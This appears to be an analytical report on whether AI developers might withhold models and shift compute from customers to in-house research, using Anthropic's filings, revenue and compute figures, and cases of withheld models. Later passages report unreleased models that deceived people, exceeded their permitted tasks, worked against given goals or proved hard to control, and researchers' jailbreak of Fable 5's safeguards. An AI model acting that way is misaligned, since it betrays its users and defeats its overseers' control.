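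The proportion has probably grown. Strauss and O'Reilly put the cloud companies' marketplaces at more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, and the exact figure appears to be 44%. If marketplace and direct sales use the same amount of compute per dollar, and customers use at most a third of Anthropic's compute, marketplace customers use up to 15% of the total and direct customers up to 19%. If Anthropic closed every service it sells directly and gave the freed chips to its researchers, research compute would rise by at most 28%. Anthropic gained more compute by buying chips. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, as in the example above, its total compute grew by at least 32% from the second quarter to the third, while ending all direct sales would have freed at most 19% of the total.

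This rough calculation assumes that all marketplace sales run on chips Anthropic can't reassign. Without that assumption, research could gain at most 50% from closing every service.

OpenAI has even less to gain from ending sales through Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. This capacity may be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own, but Microsoft would keep the chips if it stopped selling the models. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these sales since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026. OpenAI would free more compute by ending its own sales, which used about half of the compute it paid for in 2025. Moving all of that to research would have doubled its research compute.

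Google has more sources of compute for its research. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's research and products used about 46% of Google's working AI compute at the end of 2025 (range 32% to 67%). The rest went to cloud customers and uses such as recommending adverts. Google could therefore give DeepMind's researchers more compute without taking any from Gemini users.

Some of those cloud customers, including Anthropic, are rival developers. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". If research at Google became more valuable, Anthropic might get fewer chips than it had planned for, and its customers could face a shortage even if Anthropic's own priorities hadn't changed.

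### Whether developers can buy more compute instead

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute (those two, xAI, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The estimate depends on how quickly data centres install the chips they buy. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of the year, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

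Other companies have already reserved much of the remainder in long contracts, so a developer that wants it must outbid them. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it took over xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100s' worth of chips. The deal also included part of Colossus 2. At up to $15 billion a year, it could cost more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

This can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case where the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips, and a developer that wants its research to grow faster has to take compute from its customers. The choice between research and sales would then be much closer to the one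 in the earlier example, where the total was fixed at 100 units.

Compute was already scarce in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May, though they normally fall as chips age. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, far faster than anyone was adding data centres, and it later paid a premium for chips it could use immediately. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered most of its 2026 capacity before it saw this demand.

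A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily leave customers short of tokens, since newer models and better software can generate more text per chip. Anthropic's prices suggest that it wasn't simply running out of tokens to sell, because a company with far more demand than it can serve would normally charge more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The cuts were worth only about 3.5% of revenue, though, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have forced them. Anthropic could have been short of chips and still have cut prices to avoid losing customers to OpenAI.

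### What withdrawal would look like in the figures

A developer can give research a larger share of its compute without giving customers less, if its total compute grows enough. Anthropic spent at most $1.5 billion a quarter on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Research would have had to take more than 85% of the third quarter's $9.9 billion total for that spending to have fallen.

Better evidence that a developer is diverting compute from customers to research would be a fall in the compute that serves customers and a rise in research compute while customers still want more than they can get. Without that unmet demand, a developer might make the same shift because it had lost customers to a rival and had chips to spare. Rising prices, longer waiting lists or tighter usage caps would help to distinguish the two cases.

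The number of tokens also matters because customers can receive a third more text from a third less compute if a new model needs half as many chips to produce the same text. Anthropic's filing omits how many tokens it processes for customers, what each costs to produce, and how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require figures like these, just as oil companies must already report how many barrels they produce and at what cost.

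Without such figures, analysts have to work from spending, which is a poor measure of chip-hours. A developer could serve customers on cheap chips from old contracts and give its researchers expensive ones rented last month. The research share of spending would then rise even if the division of chips stayed the same. Accounting rules can also change reported spending. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a cloud service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom, and accounts for those leases more like purchased equipment. OpenAI's inference spending would drop if customers switched from its API to Microsoft's, even though nobody had lost access.

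In-house use is probably the hardest part of a developer's compute to see from outside. A developer might book the cost of an engineer's coding agent under research, or leave it in the general cost of running the service. A salesperson's use of the same model might count as a sales expense. If a developer left its staff's use in the cost of running the service, its agents could take over a growing share of the capacity that once served customers without changing the published split between research and inference.

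## Reasons to keep selling, and what AI researchers expect

A developer that moves chips from customers to research gives up some of the income that pays for its chips. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares, so outsiders can estimate how long it could manage without that income.

### How sales pay for research

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. According to Kahn, about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by use. Serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute spending, so Anthropic earned an average of at least $5.40 for each dollar it spent on compute for customers. Closing every service would have increased its researchers' compute by at most half and eliminated all of that revenue.

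Revenue from customers covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year, including research. That share follows from the $693 million operating loss that The Register reported and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation. Rijo reports a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when Anthropic was renting compute at short notice.

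Anthropic could fund itself from its savings for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts these savings at $131 billion in late October. The share sale in November should have added about $66 billion before fees. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) lists 801 million shares for the company to sell, and *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) gives the price as $83.

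Anthropic's compute bills are larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Without any sales, Anthropic's savings would cover these payments for about two years, or less if it also paid its staff.

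A developer that expected automated research to pay off within a year might take that risk. But if the payoff came late, the developer would have to raise money after losing its customers. Amodei gave the same danger as a reason for not buying more compute.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if it leaves the chips idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts its minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so delays in opening data centres also delay the payments.

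Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than its compute will cost, and many can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 15% of its compute bill for the year starting in October. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Those contracts would also make it harder for Anthropic to stop selling, since it presumably couldn't cancel them, but they may not oblige it to supply its newest model.

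Once Anthropic is committed to paying for a chip, the chip costs the same whether it serves customers or runs experiments, so moving it to research loses only the revenue from customers. But Anthropic has to pay in cash, and research brings in no cash until it leads to something the company can sell.

The effect on Anthropic's finances has been good so far. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had booked in advance. If revenue in the first half of 2026 had been 50% lower and the bill unchanged, compute and infrastructure would have cost 110% of revenue.

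Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $389.9 billion | Kahn | Purchases from those three and SpaceX |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | All cloud purchases, including from smaller suppliers |
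| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Compute commitments in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchases and leases in the November 10 amendment, mostly for compute |

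The first two rows differ by $114 billion, close to the $120.5 billion that Forlini gives as the upper limit of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX. Forlini's total seems to leave out $125.2 billion of leases for Anthropic's planned data centres. Including them would raise the total to $667–692 billion. The last two rows come from later versions of the filing. Part of the increase is probably from new deals, since Anthropic began signing the data centre leases only around the end of September.

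The $900.9 billion runs to 2045, so the $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months is a better guide to whether Anthropic could stop selling. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be slightly less than that, at $68 billion. Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

### What investors can and can't prevent

Anthropic's investors are used to very fast growth. Mowshowitz describes an increase of about 45% in one quarter as "not good growth" and notes that prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by around 4% on the news. Demand for the shares was still strong. Anthropic had expected to sell them at $70–78, and Ingram calls the sale the largest in history.

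Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote to keep the API open, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who disliked a decision to stop selling access could sell their shares or refuse to lend. That would matter because, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic still needs more compute than it has ordered.

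Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have more influence than most shareholders. They have invested in Anthropic, supply most of its cloud compute and, as Forlini points out, use its models themselves. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would take a product away from the companies it relies on for chips.

### What Anthropic has told investors about automating research

Anthropic's own use of its models has grown much faster than its sales. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) highlights a measure from the filing, the value of in-house Claude use at list prices. This value rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding share awards. Third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times first-quarter revenue.

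Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model, so neither figure is its actual cost. Part of the increase could also come from staff switching to more expensive models. And in-house use may have started so low that even after a 250-fold rise it is still well below customers' use. But if growth continued at anything like that rate, in-house use would soon compete with customers' use for chips.

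*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction, with a person supervising. The company says about 90% of the work is done "in collaboration" with Claude, so the two categories must overlap. The article also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

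In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the end point of this process "closing the loop", a future stage at which agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves its own successors. Anthropic also says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though that doesn't necessarily mean the company is making discoveries eight times as fast.

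Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop by automating its research. On his reading, Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

Anthropic added a more specific warning on November 2. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing, Anthropic expects that it may soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It bases this on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and has concluded that no existing model has crossed the threshold. It also admits that it has in the past noticed large accelerations only after they had happened.

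The warning is in the section on risks, where companies list dangers partly so that investors can't later complain of being misled. But a company selling shares also has reason to exaggerate, and IT之家 notes that sceptics could dismiss the warning as promotion. The figures on in-house use are better evidence than the forecast because they describe what has already happened.

None of this requires Anthropic to stop selling. A plan to automate research makes research compute more valuable, but it also requires much more compute, and sales pay for most of it. Anthropic has also told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight. If people have to supervise the agents, a shortage of supervisors may also limit how much compute research can use.

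### How rivals punish a developer that stops selling

A developer's customers can go elsewhere. Big Technology argues that there may be five to seven companies at the frontier, not the one or two that people once expected. It mentions Chinese open-weight models, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX, which it thinks care less about profiting from AI.

A developer's lead over open-weight models limits how long it can hold back a model without losing customers. Suppose its best model is eight months ahead of the best open-weight model. If it keeps each new model in-house for six months, the model it sells is only two months ahead of one that customers can run for the price of the chips, so it couldn't charge much more than that. If it waited longer than eight months, customers could get a better model by switching to the open-weight one. Their leaving would free up chips, but the developer would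 lose the revenue.

Anthropic may have experienced a milder version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell to 47%, from about 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of the models. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Problems with data retention put off some users of Fable, another Anthropic model. Price cuts and the time of year may also have contributed. Anthropic was still releasing new models throughout, so a developer that sold only its old ones would probably have done worse.

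This pressure depends on at least one strong rival continuing to sell. If all the leading developers shifted their chips to research at about the same time, customers could switch only to weaker or open-weight models. Each developer would then lose fewer customers by restricting access than if it had acted alone.

### Selling products instead of the model

A developer can earn money from a model without selling access to it, by using it in its own products. The newsletter Big Technology argues that a developer with only a narrow lead might reserve its best model for this. It reasons that one or two companies with a long lead can charge a large markup for the model itself, but when several companies have similarly good models, competition removes most of that markup. The profit then goes to whoever makes the best products or owns the compute to run them. Anthropic already sells Claude Code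 and Claude Design, and OpenAI has built its coding tool, Codex, into ChatGPT.

Withdrawing access in this way might free no compute, because the products would run on the same chips. If the products earned more per chip than the API did, the developer would have a reason to give customers a larger share of its compute. But a forecaster or policy analyst who needs to ask the model their own questions would lose access to it, unless one of the products suited their work.

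Replacing the lost revenue would also take time. Businesses that pay by use brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026. The amount at risk may be smaller, because some of that may have come from products such as Claude Code. But the company would still have to win over many customers who built their own software on its API, some of whom would be competing with its new products.

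A developer could instead focus on a few industries, either using its best model itself to design drugs or trade shares, or giving access to one partner in each field. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, gives the example of a special arrangement between Anthropic and the drug company Pfizer. OpenAI's exclusive deal with Jane Street is already something like this. A partner supplies the expertise that the developer lacks and can pay far more than a nonprofit could. But a drug takes years to earn anything, and a few such deals would have to be enormous to cover a compute bill of $70.7 billion a year.

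Altman disavowed the idea of keeping the best models for OpenAI's own products because, he said, concentrated power over AI is "terrifying". But he made no binding promise, and OpenAI could reverse its position if the economics changed.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether developers would release models that can do AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of the 25 interviewed, seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

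Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave qualified answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for those who expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". This claim is looser, because someone who thinks developers will keep more of their best models to themselves while still selling others could agree with it. The ten clear answers and six qualified ones to the narrower question total only 16, so at least one of the 17 either gave no clear answer to that question or expected public release.

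Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews contained each argument. One person could give several, on both sides.

| Argument | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Selling the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Compute is limited | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| **For public release** | |
| Developers need revenue and investors | 10 |
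| Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Outsiders can find valuable uses that the developer can't | 4 |
| Developers couldn't keep their advances secret anyway | 3 |

Limited compute is the only reason in the first group that would go away with more chips, and interviewees mentioned competition more often. The interviews therefore provide stronger support for the prediction that developers will hold models back than for the prediction that they will do so to free compute.

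One participant suggested that using $100,000 of compute in-house might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. That would be $10 per dollar of compute, compared with the at least $5.40 that Anthropic earned per dollar of compute spent on customers. But the participant's figure was a guess, and both figures are averages, whereas the developer's choice depends on what the next chip would add. A developer also can't pay its cloud bill with saved salaries unless it employs fewer people.

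On the other side, a startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. The $20 billion figure now looks too low for Anthropic, whose compute bill for the next year is more than three times that. A researcher at a frontier developer argued that developers have too little expertise outside AI to automate other industries themselves and would do better to trade with companies that have it. This argument also counts against the plan to work in a few industries, though less so if the developer finds partners.

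Some participants expected a company's decision to depend on how it makes money. A research group inside a large technology company could do without API revenue more easily than a company that relies on it. By this reasoning, Google could withhold a model more easily than Anthropic could. But Google has less need to withhold one to free compute, because it can also take chips from its other businesses.

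The study describes the arguments well but gives a poor estimate of how common each view is. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to spend an hour on it. Even if the sample had been random, a result of ten out of 20 would be compatible with anything from about 27% to 73% of researchers holding the view.

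The classification adds more uncertainty. Field alone drew up the categories of argument after reading the transcripts, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the arguments the same way. For the split between internal and public release, the team had Claude identify each participant's position from an anonymised transcript, with "unsure" as an option. If Claude misread two people, the share who expected internal use could be 40% or 60% instead of half.

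It is also unclear which models the participants had in mind. The interviewers asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Models on general sale in 2026 probably meet that description, since Anthropic sells the coding tools that its own engineers use. If so, the prediction that developers would keep such models to themselves, taken literally, has already failed. But participants who pictured a system that runs whole research projects without help may still prove right.

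### A forecast that the latest models would be the last on general sale

When *Model access for third-parties* was published, the strongest models, including Anthropic's Mythos, weren't available to the public. The post predicted that models of that level would go on sale within weeks, but called it plausible that they would be "the final generation of models which are widely deployed". When asked about this in the comments, the author put the chance at "Maybe 10%".

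By "widely deployed" the author meant that almost anyone could buy tokens, so a private deal with Pfizer wouldn't count. The suggested test was whether PauseAI UK, a small campaign group that wants AI development paused, could use Claude 6.

The post ranks five causes of an access gap by expected severity, with models that never go on sale first and high prices and usage limits fourth. A shortage of compute wasn't the author's main reason for expecting a gap. The author expected the US government to make releases harder because of concerns about security and competition with other countries. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees had expected the opposite, that governments would step in to stop developers from keeping models to themselves.

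A commenter asked how developers could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The author replied that sales of existing models might keep growing as more businesses learned to use them. The author added that developers could show new models privately to investors, take money from the government, or find other sources of revenue, as Amazon did when it moved beyond books. Another commenter suggested that developers could use further training and distillation to keep improving the models they sold, but never again sell the largest model from their latest training run.

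The first part of that reply fits Anthropic's accounts poorly. The company's revenue would have to keep growing just to cover the next year's compute, and growth slowed in the third quarter even though the company was releasing new models. The suggestion about distillation is harder to dismiss. Customers would still see regular improvements, so the developer would keep much of its revenue. They might not be able to tell how far their models lagged behind the ones the developer's researchers were using.

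Developers kept selling new models. By late October, Mowshowitz was discussing Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 and OpenAI's Astra as models people were using. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by then Anthropic's Fable had reached version 5.2. OpenAI's move from GPT-5 to GPT-6 is the clearest sign that June's generation wasn't the last. The author's test named Claude 6, so Anthropic's releases don't settle it.

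This outcome is weak evidence about whether the forecast was good, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The author also predicted that, more likely than not, developers won't put AI systems that are better than human researchers on general sale before building superintelligence. That prediction remains open, and it is compatible with developers continuing to sell weaker models for years.

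## Strong models kept inside or released late

Developers kept releasing new models throughout 2026 but held back several strong ones, some for two weeks and others with no planned release. They usually cited safety or a government order. No developer appears to have publicly blamed a compute shortage for withholding a whole model from customers, though a leaked Anthropic draft mentioned the cost of running one.

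### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the only one of these models with a published date of first internal use. Anthropic made it available to staff on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company first spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems. It had never run such a check before giving staff access to a model.

Outsiders learned about Mythos a month later because Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. By then a few customers were already testing the model. On April 7 Anthropic opened it to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. They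 could use it only for cybersecurity. The deployment lag was therefore six weeks for this group, and the general public never got this version.

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos because the model was too good at hacking. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In one set of tests, it reproduced a flaw and wrote code to exploit it on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. Anthropic chose to restrict access even though its safety policy didn't require it.

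In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. His claim omits OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, but OpenAI described that model as unfinished, whereas Anthropic had finished training Mythos and drafted a launch page.

Some people suspected that Anthropic delayed Mythos because it couldn't serve the model. The leaked draft described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that the real problem was a lack of compute. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the suspicion had spread by May, partly because Anthropic's service had become unreliable. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety.

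OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for money and customers, so its claim is weak evidence. But the suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic's sales had grown much faster than its supply of chips, and a large new model would have needed many more chips. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it withheld Mythos "largely" because of its hacking ability, so it may have had another reason.

Anthropic gave the partner organisations up to $100 million of free use, although it was short of chips. That is only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they are counted at list price.

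Better evidence came on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it then because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Fable 5 passes most requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which suggests a safety motive. Anthropic dealt with the cost of serving Fable 5 by charging twice as much for it as for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

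Anthropic could have sold Mythos at a high price in April, which would have covered the cost of running it and kept demand down. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic refused to sell it for ordinary work. A shortage of chips may still have made the decision easier. The timing doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic was adding both compute and safeguards between April and June.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

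Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, neither model was available.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls for this kind of purpose.

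The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, who had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried" about Mythos. Both comments appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

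The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 went back on general sale on July 1, with a cap on subscribers' usage.

By that point, Anthropic staff had been using a model of this class for 127 days, while ordinary customers had been able to buy access to one for only about three. The order also interrupted in-house use, because foreign staff lost access to the two new versions. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, so those staff could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

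Anthropic apologised to customers during the ban, argued against the order and restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls. If its chips had been worth more in research than in serving the model, the order would have given it a good excuse to leave the model off sale. However, the ban probably freed few chips, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also wanted to show strong sales before its share offering, which gave it a reason to restore the model quickly even if research needed the compute.

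### GPT-5.6 Sol

The release of OpenAI's next model was restricted in a similar but milder way. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days before a release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, announced that access would start with a small group of partners at the government's request. About 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI gave the government their names. General release followed on July 9, after the administration had approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

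The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI gave no date for first internal use, but it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and repairing the model's safeguards before the preview, so the full deployment lag must have been longer. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that government control of access shouldn't become "the long-term default".

A shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the restriction, which also covered Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI sells for a fifth of Sol's price. If OpenAI had been short of chips, it would have had reason to release Luna immediately and hold back only Sol.

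OpenAI mentioned capacity for only one service, a planned version of Sol running at up to 750 tokens per second on chips from the company Cerebras. It said it would limit this service to selected customers "as we expand capacity". In the same announcement, OpenAI gave a government request as the reason for a different limit.

Safety testing doesn't seem to have used much compute either. OpenAI's automated attempts to break the safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done this in about eight minutes. The delay came from the time people needed to repair the safeguards and satisfy officials.

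### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's "Model 2" comes closest to being a strong research tool that a developer keeps for itself. Anthropic disclosed it on August 14 in a 186-page report on its models' risks. Staff use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Gwern described a very similar use in early 2025.

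Anthropic did not publish a date for Model 2's first use. The risk report covers events up to about July 15, so staff were probably using the model by then. As of August, outsiders could not buy access to it, and Anthropic had no plan to release it.

Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it probably the best model in the world at the time. Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Two measures in the risk report give different impressions of its lead:

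- On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.
- On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give it general skills that its staff wouldn't need. The research score fits that explanation. But Mythos Preview beat its successor by 4.5 points on the research test, so an eight-point lead over the Preview may not mean much.

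Anthropic told Axios that it wasn't selling the model because Model 2 is one of the "exploratory versions" it routinely trains without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The same risk report supports this by describing a Model 1, about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic didn't expect to use widely even in-house. A developer that trains models to learn from them will end up with some that it never sells.

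Yet staff don't use most experiments heavily. Whatever Anthropic first trained Model 2 for, by the summer it was a working tool that only Anthropic's researchers had. Mowshowitz offers other possible reasons for keeping it in-house. It might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to speed up its rivals. Mowshowitz also notes that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would weaken the commercial case for releasing something stronger, particularly if it cost more to run.

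None of these reasons is a shortage of compute. Keeping Model 2 in-house saved chips only if it takes more compute to run than the models on sale, and that figure isn't public. Customers may even have benefited from Model 2 indirectly, if Anthropic used data from it to help train the updated versions of Fable and Mythos released about two weeks after the risk report.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing some work on models. It had already slowed the release of its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. Sam Altman also described OpenAI's unreleased models as misaligned to "various degrees", meaning they sometimes worked against the goals people had given them.

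Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called the delay perhaps the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of hacking. Mythos looks like an earlier case, although Anthropic restricted a finished model, while OpenAI interrupted work on one still in development.

The delay in releasing GPT-6 Astra was short. On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly and limit only its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers were using the model by the autumn.

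Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, never came out, though OpenAI had planned to release it in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It deceived people more and was more likely to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. There is no public date for its first internal use.

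Those faults also make a model a poor research assistant. An agent that misreports experimental results can waste more of researchers' time than it saves, so OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted to keep GPT-6.1 Astra for itself. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after they would have got the shelved version.

### OpenAI's mathematics model

Retraction Watch reported that on October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI still hadn't released the model as of late November.

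OpenAI must have been using the model before October 6, but it seems not to have published when it first used the model or why it kept it in-house. The model might have been an experiment like Model 2, or it might have failed OpenAI's safety standards or cost too much to sell. Most of the problems needed only one prompt, but one prompt can start a very long run, so the number of prompts is weak evidence of how much compute was used.

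OpenAI gave outsiders the model's results instead of the model, so mathematicians can use the proofs but can't choose the next problem. Anthropic did something similar in November, when one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Economists and forecasters would find published results a poor substitute for access, because developers are less likely to pick their questions.

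It isn't clear that either model counts as an internal deployment as Charnock and colleagues use the term, because solving mathematics problems doesn't by itself shape a company's AI research or infrastructure. But a model that can settle open questions in mathematics would probably also help improve algorithms, and a developer could use it for both.

### What staff told Axios

Some people at the developers want to make this kind of arrangement permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people who know about the internal debates, said the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and, in internal tests, difficult or impossible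 to control.

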